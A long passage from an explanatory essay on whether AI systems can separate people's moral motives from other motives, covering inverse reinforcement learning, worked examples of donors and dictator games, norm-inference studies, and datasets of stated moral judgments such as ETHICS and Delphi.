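Evidence other than behaviour might also help. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his were stronger, and she decides to call. She may want his money and think, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and think from his confidence that she probably will. These two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. An observer who could read the procedure in Alice's head might find out whether it estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are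 good, or estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they are bad.

This works only if we know that the part of the procedure labelled "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning, and the parts of a brain have no such labels. Still, the example shows that the theorem is about behaviour, and that two people who behave identically can differ internally in ways that are relevant to what they want.

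### Splitting a reward that is already known

Suppose that an observer has overcome all this and knows the householder's reward function exactly. To find her moral judgment, he still has to divide it into a moral part, M, and a part for everything else, N:

R(s, a) = M(s, a) + N(s, a)

There is always more than one way to do this. Take any function k, add it to the moral part, and subtract it from the other:

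M′ = M + k and N′ = N − k

The total is still R, so every planner returns the same policy as before, and no behaviour could be evidence for one division over the other. This inference follows by simple arithmetic from Armstrong and Mindermann's setup, but it is not a theorem in their paper. It matters at least as much as the theorem for identifying moral motives, because it applies even to a perfectly rational person whose reward function is known.

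The householder's 2 units in favour of giving, for example, could be 1.5 from conviction and 0.5 from the wish for a good name, or 3 from conviction and −1 from dislike of parting with money. In the second case, she is more principled than one would guess from her gift. Studying more situations does not help by itself, because k can differ in each. An observer of a hundred situations would have to work out two hundred unknown parts from a hundred totals.

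An observer who wants to separate a donor's motives needs an assumption about how they carry over between situations, such as that her conviction about sick children does not depend on who is holding the collection tin. The view that good models can separate motives relies on assumptions of this kind, which need not be far-fetched. Economists face the same problem when they separate the value of a garden from the value of a good school in house prices, and they deal with it by assuming that a garden adds about as much in one street as in the next. Such an assumption is harder to check for moral motives because conviction is not sold on its own.

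Even a model that adds moral and other motives together makes an assumption about how people decide. Some people treat a promise as settling what they will do, without weighing it against the drawbacks of keeping it. For them, there may be no specific amount that morality contributed to the decision.

### Christiano on modelling mistakes

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, came to a similar conclusion without any theorems. His "easy goal inference problem" is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of what that person would do after any possible sequence of experiences. Christiano thinks this problem is wide open, even though it leaves out every practical obstacle a real system would face.

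Christiano writes that the error model, a system's model of a person's mistakes, "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair", because the point of inferring goals is to do better than the person. A system that only has to match an expert can copy her. To improve on her, it has to determine which of her decisions to keep and which to throw out, and that depends entirely on its error model.

Ordinary machine learning gives little help in separating a person's values from her mistakes. Engineers usually judge a model by how accurately it predicts, but a perfectly accurate model of a person would reproduce her mistakes too, and its accuracy would not show which of her decisions were good. Christiano doubts that the problem has a principled answer. He thinks the human brain, if it is optimising any single thing, is most likely optimising something like reproductive success, which is not the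 answer people were hoping for.

The same argument applies to motives as to mistakes. A model that predicts charitable gifts perfectly must predict the gifts people make out of embarrassment as well as those they believe in, so training it only for accuracy does not require it to separate the two. It might separate them anyway if that improved its predictions, but the training would still not determine which group it should treat as reflecting the donors' values.

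Christiano calls learning from behaviour a particularly promising angle on AI safety. He thinks it works in narrow domains, where people are roughly rational and a crude model of their errors is good enough. Driving from one place to another is such a domain, which fits the success of Google Maps, but designing a city or running a company is not. Charitable giving probably isn't either, because people disagree about what counts as an error there.

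### How people manage to read each other

People often agree about what somebody wants. If a friend gets drunk and knocks over a chest of drawers, nobody supposes that he planned it. Armstrong and Mindermann address this apparent counterexample to the theorem in their conclusion. They reply that the theorem also applies to human observers, so people must be relying on shared assumptions that they did not learn from observation.

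Armstrong develops this answer in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. He argues that attributing preferences to someone means taking a stance towards them, not stating a plain fact about them. People find one stance natural because evolution gave them similar equipment for empathy, which they use on themselves and each other. An AI system without this equipment could predict human behaviour perfectly and still conclude that people are always fully rational. Armstrong writes that it "would not be wrong", but its stance would be useless to us. He thinks part of the challenge is getting human empathy into the machine, so that it divides behaviour into wants and mistakes where we would.

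A reader called Veedrac objected that this makes preferences much too subjective. Veedrac compared preferences to temperature. Temperature scales are arbitrary, and one could even give hotter things lower numbers, but some things really are hotter than others. Likewise, people really do like some things more than others, because liking is a state of mind. Armstrong answered that a generic outside observer would not find any particular set of preferences in us. This does not worry him, because it is enough that we can work out our preferences using our own empathy and reflection.

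Veedrac rightly points out that a policy describes what people do but not what it feels like. If feelings are part of what makes something a preference, the theorem shows only that one kind of evidence is inadequate. But this doesn't help an observer who has only the behaviour, and even a full record of a person's feelings would not show which of them belong to her moral judgment.

Language models may make the gap smaller than Armstrong feared. They learn from large amounts of text in which people explain each other's motives, and could pick up the shared assumptions behind those explanations. The theorem does not rule this out. But the models would also pick up the faults in those assumptions, including people's habit of overestimating self-interest.

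### Learning about people who make mistakes

Another reply is that researchers can learn some biases from behaviour instead of assuming them. A man who puts his alarm clock across the bedroom evidently expects to want something in the morning that he does not want now. Armstrong and Mindermann cite several programs that infer people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning or giving too much weight to the present. They also describe as a promising first try a project that first assumes people are roughly rational and then adjusts the planner to fit what people do.

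These methods work because the researcher assumes something in advance. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study by Axel Anderson and colleagues of professional tennis players, whose choices of where to serve were not the best available. The researchers assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and concluded that the players had mistaken beliefs about which serves work. The assumption is very plausible for professionals, but without it one could just as well conclude that they enjoy serving wide. Similarly, someone watching the man with the alarm clock has to decide whether his evening plan or his morning impulse is his real preference. Rawat and Rust find relatively little work so far on inferring the rewards of people who are not fully rational.

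Some recent work looks for a set of possible reward functions rather than a single one. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, study what a system can learn from several people who all perform a task imperfectly. The system is given a limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best possible, and it rules out every reward function on which someone would have exceeded her limit. Adding a person can shrink the set of remaining reward functions but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that the set can come close to the right one even if nobody in the data is nearly perfect, provided that the people together cover enough of the possibilities.

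In the example of the two callers at the door, the method rules out the perverse householder. Under her reward function, she loses 2 units at each visit, the most she could lose, so any stricter limit on losses excludes her. The method does not rule out the habitual householder, because someone who values every outcome equally can never fall short of the best one. Kim and colleagues also encounter this problem, and add further rules to avoid reward functions that are flat or nearly flat.

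With this method, the system may reject the true reward function if someone sets the declared limits too low, and behaviour alone cannot show whether they are too low. The limits are numerical normative assumptions. Declaring them is still better than assuming perfect rationality, because a person can inspect and dispute the numbers.

People may also still be finding out what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, an observer watches someone whose choices improve with experience. If he knows only that her average loss per decision shrinks towards zero, he can learn which option is best for her but, in general, nothing more. The proof uses the example of someone who always picks the same option. She may value only that option or value all the options equally, and her choices would be optimal in either case.

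The observer can learn more if her choices follow the exponential formula, because he can then learn from her mistakes. If she gives at 88 percent of visits and β is 1, he can work backwards to find that giving is worth about 2 units more to her than refusing. If β is 2, the same 88 percent means a difference of only 1 unit. So he can recover the size of her preferences only by assuming a value for β, which sets the scale.

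A range of reward functions is good enough for many purposes. Rawat and Rust report that some predictions about new circumstances are the same for every reward function that fits the data. An assistant choosing between two hospitals does not need to know exactly what its owner values if all the candidate reward functions rank the same hospital higher. An observer could narrow down the moral part of a reward in a similar way, but would need a limit on the motives themselves. If he had good grounds for believing that reputation, awkwardness and every other non-moral motive together added at most 0.8 units to the householder's wish to give, he could conclude that at least 1.2 of the 2 units came from conviction.

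## The view that models and varied circumstances can separate motives

Optimists accept that one gift at the door shows almost nothing about why the householder gave. They treat mixed motives as an ordinary inference problem, like diagnosing an infection. A doctor who can't tell from a fever alone which infection a patient has orders a test that gives different results for different infections. Similarly, the observer writes down a model with a term for each motive that might matter, then looks at how the householder acts in other circumstances, where those motives would lead to different choices.

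A researcher who tries to separate motives still has to assume something about how people decide, since Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this can't be inferred from behaviour alone. The usual assumptions are that people mostly choose what they value more, and that a motive keeps its strength from one situation to the next unless something relevant to it has changed.

### The watched donor

Suppose giving costs the householder 10 units, her moral concern for the hospital is worth m units to her, and being watched adds s units. She gives at the door if m + s is more than 10, and in private if m alone is more than 10.

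Suppose a woman gives to a hospital charity collector at her door. Her moral concern might have a weight of 12 and being watched a weight of 0, or the weights might be 2 and 9. In either case she would give to every collector, so a year of observing her at the door would not show which weights are right. Then the hospital mails her a donation envelope, which she can throw away without anyone knowing. She sends it back with money if the weights are 12 and 0, but throws it away if they are 2 and 9.

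The envelope distinguishes these two women but does not measure their motives. If her money never arrives, the observer learns that m is below 10 and that s makes up the difference, which fits (5, 6) as well as (2, 9). To measure them, he also has to vary the cost. Suppose the hospital asks for different amounts, and she posts money back only when giving costs her less than 2 units, but gives at the door whenever it costs less than 11. Then m is 2, and s is 11 − 2 = 9.

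Real people are less consistent than this. With the exponential formula and a β of 1, the woman with (12, 0) gives at the door 88 percent of the time and the woman with (2, 9) gives 73 percent of the time. After one gift at the door, an observer who began by thinking the two equally likely should be only 55 percent confident that the giver is the principled woman. That small shift happens only because the first woman's motives add up to 12 and the second woman's to 11. If being watched added 10 instead of 9 for the second woman, no number of visits to the door would separate them. The envelope is much more informative. If the money comes back, his confidence rises from 55 percent to above 99.9 percent, and if it doesn't, it drops to about 13 percent.

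Now suppose the town council starts to fine households that give nothing, and avoiding the fine is worth p units to her. At the door, she gives if m + s + p is more than 10. Comparing the door with the envelope may no longer isolate the effect of being watched. If the council learns of refusals only from the collector, neither it nor the neighbours will know if she throws the envelope away, so the comparison measures s and p together. To separate them, the observer also needs to see what she does when the council would know of a refusal but the neighbours would not, such as when a confidential tax form has a box for donations.

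| Who would know if she refused | Her motives for giving | Highest cost at which she gives |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour and council | m + s + p | 11 |
| Council only | m + p | 7 |
| Nobody | m | 2 |

With these figures, being watched by a neighbour is worth 4 units, the fine is worth 5, and moral concern is worth 2. The observer can also check whether the motives add up. If they do, she should give at a cost of up to 6 when only a neighbour would know and no fine applies, for example on a street just outside the town boundary. If she instead gives at up to 8, being watched is worth 6 units without the fine and only 4 with it, perhaps because a gift earns her less credit when everyone knows the law required it. The observer would then know that he needs a more complicated model.

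Calling m "moral concern" is a weakness, because m is whatever still makes her give when no neighbour or official will find out. It could include habit, hope of heaven, or the pleasure of thinking of herself as generous. Each of these needs its own term and a situation that changes it but not the others. Economists have run many experiments on giving that vary some of these motives, but an observer can only test for the ones he has thought of.

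An AI system that learns by watching people at home has an additional problem, because people may act differently when they know it is watching. If the householder knows that her assistant records what she does with her post, her decision about the envelope is no longer private. The assistant could record her secretly, but few people would accept that as a way of learning their values.

### Payoffs that tell people apart

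In a dictator game, one player chooses how much each of two players gets, and the other has to accept it. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) used a two-option version in *Inferring Hidden Motives* to study how people work out each other's motives. In their first experiment, 83 undergraduates watched four computer-controlled characters make choices and predicted what each would do next.

The characters differed in how much weight they put on each player's points. The utilitarian character valued both players' points equally, and the selfish one valued only its own. The competitive one valued its own points and disliked the other player's points just as strongly. The masochistic one disliked its own points and ignored the other player's. The table shows which characters accepted an option, given how many points each player gained or lost compared with the alternative.

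| Chooser's points | Other player's points | Utilitarian | Selfish | Competitive | Masochistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | +4 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| +2 | +4 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| +4 | +2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| +4 | −2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| +2 | −4 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| −2 | −4 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| −4 | −2 | No | No | No | Yes |
| −4 | +2 | No | No | No | Yes |

In four of the eight rows, the chooser has more at stake than the other player, so the utilitarian, selfish and competitive characters all choose the option that is best for themselves. Someone who saw only such choices could not learn whether the chooser cared about anyone else, no matter how many they saw.

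To tell the utilitarian from the selfish character, an observer needs a choice in which a small sacrifice brings the other player a large gain, or a small gain causes the other player a large loss. The selfish and competitive characters differ only when both players gain or both lose, and the other player has more at stake. If the chooser is one of the four characters, the first two rows are enough to identify which one, while even a thousand badly chosen questions may not be. The utilitarian accepts both options, the selfish character accepts only the second, the competitive one accepts neither, and the masochist accepts only the first.

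Stanley and colleagues then compared models of how their participants had learned. In the model that best matched the participants' predictions, an observer gives a probability to each possible pair of weights and adjusts all the probabilities a little after every choice. Its total error was 5,811. Models in which the observer never learned, or remembered only the last choice, had errors above 10,000. The best of more than 15,000 models that sorted choosers into a few fixed types had an error of about 8,500. People seem to judge motives by degrees, much as the optimist recommends.

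But the right evidence does not help an observer who is already confident in his beliefs. In the researchers' simulations, learners that began very uncertain about a chooser's altruism ended with estimates that correlated strongly with the truth (0.79 to 0.91). For learners that began most confident, the correlations were negative. This matters for any system that starts with the common human assumption that other people are mostly selfish.

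### The weights of 73 students

The characters in the first experiment had simple motives because the researchers had written them. In the second experiment, 73 undergraduates took turns as chooser and predictor, in groups of four to eight. Each option gave each player between 1 and 5 points at random, which allows 625 different games, and players had eight seconds to respond. Stanley and colleagues then compared 476 formulas for what an option is worth to a chooser. The best one, leaving out its exponents for the moment, was:

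value = a · (own gain) + b · (other's gain) − e · (points behind) − g · (points ahead)

The gains are measured against the alternative option. The weight a stands for self-interest, b for altruism, e for envy at having less than the other player, and g for guilt at having more. The full formula raises each gain and difference to a power, so a difference of 4 points can count for more or less than twice as much as a difference of 2.

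The average fitted weights were 0.68 for self-interest, 0.05 for altruism, 0.02 for envy and 0.26 for guilt. Altruism averaged close to zero because about half of the choosers had a negative weight. Leaving it out of the formula still worsened the fit by about 442 points on a criterion where a gap of 10 counts as decisive.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for how selfish the students were, reporting that they valued their own points about three, seven or nine times as much as the other player's. The figure of nine comes from only 30 people, because the researchers left out everyone with a negative weight for self-interest or altruism. The paper also gives the share of people with negative altruism as 27 percent in the introduction and 51 percent in the results.

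There is a more interesting problem with separating altruism from guilt. In a footnote, the researchers point out that if points count in simple proportion, a single term for inequality is redundant, because changes to the other weights can always make up for it. They suggest that splitting the term into envy and guilt solves this, but some arithmetic shows that the split is not enough. Compare two choosers, both with all the exponents set to 1:

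| | Self-interest | Altruism | Envy | Guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First chooser | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Second chooser | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

The formula measures each option's gains against the other option, so the weights for self-interest and altruism count twice when a chooser compares the two, once for a gain under one option and once for a loss under the other. The weights for envy and guilt count only once. When ahead, both choosers value an extra point for the other player at 0.36. For the first chooser, this is 2 × 0.05 for altruism plus 0.26 for reduced guilt, and for the second it is 2 × 0.15 plus 0.06. Both value an extra point for themselves at 1.10. Their totals also match when they are behind, so they make the same choices in all 625 games. The first hardly cares about other people but feels bad about having more than they do. The second cares three times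 as much about other people's points but envies people who have more than she does.

Researchers can tell these two people apart only if the exponents differ from 1. In the full formula, the average fitted exponents were 0.83 for self-interest, 1.34 for altruism and 1.38 for envy and guilt. The separate weights for altruism and guilt therefore depend on the exact shapes of these curves, which the researchers estimated from students' quick decisions about a few points. The random payoffs were a good idea and rule out many combinations of motives, but varying the circumstances separates two motives only if they respond differently to the variation in the model.

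The weights may also not measure the motives they are named after. Stanley and colleagues wanted to study preferences about outcomes alone, and they did not vary how visible a choice was or let players manage their reputations. But the students met the same partners repeatedly and knew the odds of meeting them again. Apparent guilt could therefore be fear of a partner's revenge, and apparent spite could be punishment for an earlier choice. The researchers accept that such motives probably affected the choices. Because the chance of a rematch varied, they could compare choices made when a rematch was likely with choices made when it was not, but they leave that to future research.

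### An AI that learned to share onions

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, went further and had AI agents act on what they had learned from people. The study used a version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which players make soup under a time limit. Two chefs work in separate halves of a kitchen and score 10 points for each soup they deliver. The chef on the left has onions close to the stove, while the chef on the right has to walk much farther for them. The left-hand chef can save the other the walk by leaving an onion on a bridge between the two halves, but this takes time away from making soup.

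The participants were 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each played three one-minute rounds, on the left in Rounds 1 and 3 and on the right in Round 2. A bot controlled the other chef, though the participants did not know this. In Round 1, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The researchers had expected Latino participants to share more, based on earlier work on collectivism. Culture may not explain the whole difference, because women made up 78 percent of the White group and 52 percent of the Latino group, and gender also influenced how people played.

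The researchers cut the Round 1 games into 2,958 short recordings, each beginning when a player picked up an onion and ending when the player put it down. In 476 of them, the player left the onion on the bridge. The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning to produce a reward function for each group, based on 18 numbers that described the state of the game, such as the player's position and whether the other chef had an onion. Both functions put a high value on onions in the player's own pot. The Latino group's function put a higher value than the White group's on an onion on the bridge and on the other chef holding an onion. If the player having the onion is worth 1, the other chef having it is worth 0.27 in the Latino group's function and 0.08 in the White group's.

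Oliveira and colleagues tested whether these values carried over to new situations. They moved the onions, players and counters to create six new kitchens. Helping took fewer steps than cooking in some kitchens, and as many or more in others. In all six kitchens, without further training, the reward function learned from Latino players assigned sharing a higher value, relative to cooking, than the one learned from White players did.

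In the second test, an agent with a good income decided, 100 times in a row, whether to give one unit of money to a poorer agent. Both had unpredictable expenses. The researchers kept the values learned in the soup-making task and translated its features by hand, so that "other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource". The agent with the Latino group's values donated more often.

This second result is weaker than it sounds, because an agent that gets a reward of 0.27 when another has money can be expected to give more than one that gets 0.08. The test mostly confirms that the numbers were carried over correctly into the agents' rewards. The agents also tended to give more when they were well off and the other had run out of money. This pattern may come more from the researchers' design than from the players, because the researchers made the reward depend on whether each agent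 had any money at all, with a penalty for going broke. No people played the donation game, so nobody knows whether these participants would have given as the agents did.

### What went into the learned altruism

Like m + s at the door, the value of 0.27 includes everything that led players to leave onions on the bridge. One possible influence was the exclamation mark that appeared as a call for help whenever the bot walked past the bridge empty-handed. Some players may have shared because they thought the kitchen was unfair, others because it is uncomfortable to ignore someone who keeps asking, and others because they took the exclamation mark as an instruction. None of the 18 numbers indicated whether the bot had just asked for help, so any effect of asking ended up in the value of sharing.

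In Round 2, the researchers also randomly assigned half of the participants to a bot that gave them onions and half to a bot that never did. Those who received help shared about twice as many onions per soup in Round 3 as in Round 1, while sharing hardly changed among the others. The participants who received help may have been returning a favour, copying what they had seen, or responding to what they had learned about how much an onion helps.

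This influence did not affect the learned values, because the researchers trained the agents only on Round 1, before anyone had received help. If they had trained the agents on Round 3 with the same 18 numbers, players who had just received a favour would have seemed to care more about other people in general. An agent with those values would have been generous even to someone who had never helped anybody.

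The random assignment in Round 2 is a good example of what the optimist recommends, because it changed one possible influence and left the rest alone. The researchers could do the same for requests by giving half of the players a silent bot. The difference in sharing between the two groups would show how much of it depended on being asked. In the donation game, the poorer agent never asks for anything, so if the players shared mainly because the bot kept asking, an agent with values learned from them will be more generous there than they would be.

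Participants also received a flat payment however many soups they made, so they lost points and time by giving away an onion, but no money. The value of 1 for keeping the onion therefore reflects a wish to do well in a game. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the groups might change if soups were worth money. They also did not ask participants about their beliefs or intentions, so they have nothing to compare the learned values with.

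### Learning a person's value system

In both experiments, the researchers fitted the weights first and gave them moral names afterwards, or at least named them without checking what people had in mind. Another approach is to define each value before looking at anyone's choices. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) do this in two steps in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

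They start with a list of values that matter in some field. For each value, experts compare pairs of behaviours and rate how much better one serves it than the other. A neural network learns from these ratings to score any behaviour on that value. In the second step, inverse reinforcement learning uses a person's behaviour to estimate how much weight she gives to each score. Her reward function is then a weighted sum:

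R(s, a) = w₁ · R₁(s, a) + w₂ · R₂(s, a) + …

where R₁ is the score for the first value and w₁ is its weight.

Their running example is a choice between two roads. The city route is quick but burns a lot of fuel, so it scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability. The motorway is slower but burns less, and scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability rates the city route at 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway at 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4. She takes the motorway, even though she cares most about speed. An observer who assumed that people always act on their most important value would misjudge her priorities.

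The researchers tested the method on simulated agents, whose true weights they knew. In a simulated burning building, firefighters weighed professionalism, which includes not taking reckless risks, against saving as many people as possible. The method recovered their weights almost exactly. For an agent with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, for instance, it estimated 0.401 and 0.601.

The method did less well with simulated drivers on part of Shanghai's road network, who weighed sustainability, comfort and efficiency. One driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, but the method estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. With these estimates, it still chose the same routes as the driver, apart from ties, and agreed with the driver's ranking of random pairs of routes 95 percent of the time. The estimates were wrong because roads that save time in this network also tend to save fuel,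 so the driver's routes fit many combinations of weights for efficiency and sustainability.

This is the same problem as in the watched donor example. The method already had the driver's complete policy, so more trips of the same kind would not have helped. It needed trips on which saving time meant burning more fuel. The error is harmless as long as the faster road also uses less fuel, but if the faster road used more, an assistant with these estimates might choose a slower, greener one for this driver.

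The most important limitation for separating moral from other motives is that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume people choose according to their values and consider anything else only to break ties. A householder who gave out of embarrassment would violate this assumption, and the method would attribute her gift to concern for sick children. Researchers could add reputation and fear of fines to the list of values, but experts would then have to rate how well each act serves a person's reputation, and the observer would need situations in which reputation and conviction conflict. The list is already not purely moral, since drivers who value efficiency are mostly saving their own time.

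The researchers also built the simulated agents to satisfy the method's assumptions, so the results show only that the method works if real people satisfy them too. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say it is unclear how far their results apply to real data, and their main aim for future work is to find a suitable real-world case.

### Rules that everyone obeys

Laws and customs lead people with quite different goals to avoid the same things, which personal motives usually do not. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the example of aggressive and cautious city drivers, who are all subject to the same speed limits and lane boundaries. The method it proposes sorts people into groups with similar preferences and then looks for constraints that all the groups share. If only cautious drivers stay out of an empty lane, they may just prefer to, but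 if aggressive drivers also stay out when using it would save them time, there is probably a rule against it.

Varied tasks are essential here as well. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, infer a rule when someone passes up an act that would have served their goal well. With only one task to learn from, their method tends to forbid everything the person did not do. A kitchen robot that had only seen people make sandwiches might infer a rule against touching the dishwasher. Once it has also seen them clear the table, it can drop that rule and keep the one against breaking plates. *CoCoRL*, the method in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023), does not even need to know each person's goal, but it assumes that they all obey the rules.

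Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, allow for occasional rule violations. In their simulated world, agents collect apples near a river that gradually becomes polluted. Three experienced agents follow five rules, such as not taking apples from someone else's territory. A newcomer watches them and considers 68 possible rules. After each action, the newcomer raises its confidence in the rules that would make that action likely and lowers its confidence in the others. If an agent walks past ripe apples on a neighbour's land, that is evidence of a rule, because self-interest alone would have led the agent to take them.

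After 300 steps, the newcomer had learned 83 percent of the real rules on average, but only 32 percent of the rules it had inferred were real. It wrongly inferred that agents must not move when the river is more than 55 percent polluted, only because the river never got that dirty while the cleaner was doing its job. It also tended to miss the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner, because the farmer had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed, which looked the same as having no duty.

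Even a perfect list of rules would not explain why people follow them. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's model, breaking a rule lowers an agent's utility by a certain amount, and that one number could stand for a guilty conscience, a neighbour's disapproval or a fine. The researchers say they study how agents learn the content of rules and leave open what motivates them to comply. Their experiments included no punishments, and they gave the agents a built-in preference for obeying. When they put three such agents together with no established rules, the agents still converged on some, many of which served no purpose.

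*NormGym* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can pick up unfamiliar rules about things like queues and seats, makes the separation explicit. It defines a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by sanctions that others can see. A newcomer has to work out the norm from what the others do and from the penalties that it and they receive. An agent that does well has learned what the community punishes, but not necessarily what anyone in it thinks is wrong.

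The residents of a street might all clear the snow from the pavement outside their houses by nine in the morning, but for different reasons. Some think it would be wrong to let an elderly neighbour fall. Others do it because everyone does and people would talk if they stopped, and a few worry about a council fine. An AI system that manages a household's chores could learn the rule within a week. It could not infer from the rule whether to keep clearing the snow after the council abolished the fine, or on a morning when the whole street was away and only a stranger might walk past.

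The system could learn more in the same way as the observer of the watched donor. If residents kept clearing the snow after the fine had gone, the fine was not what kept them doing it. If they also cleared it when no neighbour could see, gossip could not be the whole explanation, although habit might be. But the system would need to observe mornings when there was no fine or no neighbour watching, and these are rare when everyone obeys the rule all the time.

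A shared rule is also no more likely than a personal preference to be a moral one. People in Britain drive on the left, but they don't think it is immoral for the French to drive on the right. A vegetarian who lives among meat-eaters, however, may be acting on a deep moral conviction. A method that separates shared rules from individual preferences would classify her refusal to eat meat as a preference, just as it would a dislike of olives.

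## The view that AI should learn from stated judgments and agreed norms

An AI system that manages a household's chores could learn why people clear their snow by reading the messages neighbours send each other, without waiting to see who still shovels on a morning when no fine applies. One neighbour writes that it would be awful if the old man at number 12 slipped, and another asks whether the council ever really fines anyone. They shovel the same pavement at the same hour, but in their messages they give different reasons for doing it.

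Supporters of this view think AI should start from what people say is right or wrong rather than from their choices, because people already separate moral reasons from other reasons when they talk. Everyday language has different words for what is wrong, illegal, rude and unwise. A householder who says "I ought to have given something, but I couldn't be bothered" separates her moral judgment from her behaviour, whereas a record of her gifts would show only the behaviour. People also argue about right and wrong with strangers and write rules for people they will never meet, so they have to find reasons that others might accept.

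A stated judgment is what a person says is right or wrong when asked. It may be biased or insincere, but it is at least about morality. Some researchers want AI systems to learn from large collections of stated judgments. Others want them to follow standards that people have agreed on, whatever each person privately values. In both cases, someone has to decide which statements are moral judgments or which standards to adopt, and the proposals differ widely on who should decide.

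### Early collections of moral judgments

In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues chose stated judgments over inverse reinforcement learning. Their ETHICS dataset has more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday morality. For everyday morality, paid online workers wrote short scenarios in which the narrator does or doesn't do something clearly wrong. Other workers then relabelled the scenarios, and the researchers discarded those that caused much disagreement. The best model they tested averaged 71 percent on the ordinary test questions and 48 percent on a harder set.

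The well-being questions in ETHICS measure something closer to self-interest than to morality. Workers ranked pairs of events by how pleasant each event would be for the person experiencing it. A utilitarian needs this information, but it becomes a moral matter only when combined with the claim that everyone's pleasure counts.

A year later, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Delphi, a system trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments. Delphi matched the human labels on 92.8 percent of examples it had not seen. GPT-3, a leading language model of the day, matched them on 60.2 percent, or 82.8 percent when its prompt included thirty examples. Delphi could also adjust to context. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

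Delphi's public demonstration went less well. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, it rated spending $15 billion on one's children's Christmas presents as wasteful, but not spending $15 million. Visitors to the website also easily got it to produce racist and sexist verdicts, and a disclaimer appeared within days.

### Labels that mix morality with health and manners

Delphi's training data also undermined the main advantage of learning from stated judgments. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that many of the judgments are not moral ones. Delphi rated drinking soy milk as "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, but doing so is unwise, not immoral. It also answered "you shouldn't" about coffee for both Mormons and pregnant women, presumably because of a religious rule in the first case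 and medical advice in the second.

The word "should" causes much of this trouble. Someone who asks "Should I do my homework?" may want to know what would satisfy her desires, what would serve her goals, or what the rules require. Talat and colleagues say that only the question about rules could be ethical, and even then she may mean only the school's rules. People usually know which question they are asking, but a dataset that labels unhealthy, rude and cruel acts all as "bad" loses the distinctions that made people's words better evidence than their choices.

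Jiang and colleagues defended the mixture in a later account of the project, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025). They cite recent arguments in moral psychology that there is no coherent distinction between moral norms and social conventions, and say they therefore included a wide range of both. This would justify treating rudeness and cruelty as the same kind of thing, but not including the soy milk, because an allergy is not a convention. If an assistant tells the householder she should give to the hospital, she needs to know whether it means that giving is right or that it will lower her tax bill.

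### Moral judgments without human labels

Human labels are expensive to collect, and the people who supply them disagree. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tested whether language models could label moral claims without human labels. The study used base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet trained further to act as chatbots. Such models may already have learned how people use moral words from the large amount of human writing in their training data, in which case researchers only need to draw this knowledge out.

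The method, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for the set of labels that makes the most sense to the model as a whole:

1. The program gives random true-or-false labels to a few claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice."
2. It picks another claim, or one that already has a label, and the model proposes a label in light of all the others.
3. The program repairs any contradictions, such as labels on which A is better than B and B is better than A.
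4. It keeps the new set of labels if the set scores higher than the old one. It sometimes keeps a lower-scoring set too, so that the search doesn't get stuck.

The score has this form:

score = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − C

Here xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ is its label. P is the probability the model gives that label, given all the other claims and their labels. C is a penalty for contradictions, and α sets how much predictability matters compared with consistency.

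Suppose the only two claims are that quitting without notice is polite and that giving a month's notice is considerate. If the labels are "false" and "true", the model might assign each label a probability of 0.9 given the other, and the logarithms add up to about −0.2. If both labels are "true", the probabilities might drop to 0.2 each, for a total of about −3.2. The sensible labels would therefore score higher in the search, although nobody has told the program anything about quitting jobs.

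Coherence does not guarantee that the model has found the right concept. Alizadeh and colleagues note that earlier methods, which checked only for logical consistency, often failed because irrelevant features of the text can be consistent too. Predictability helps, but a set of labels with every answer reversed might also be fairly predictable, like the choices of the householder who always picks the opposite of what she wants. The models probably avoid reversing the labels because they have often read "true" and "false" used in their ordinary senses.

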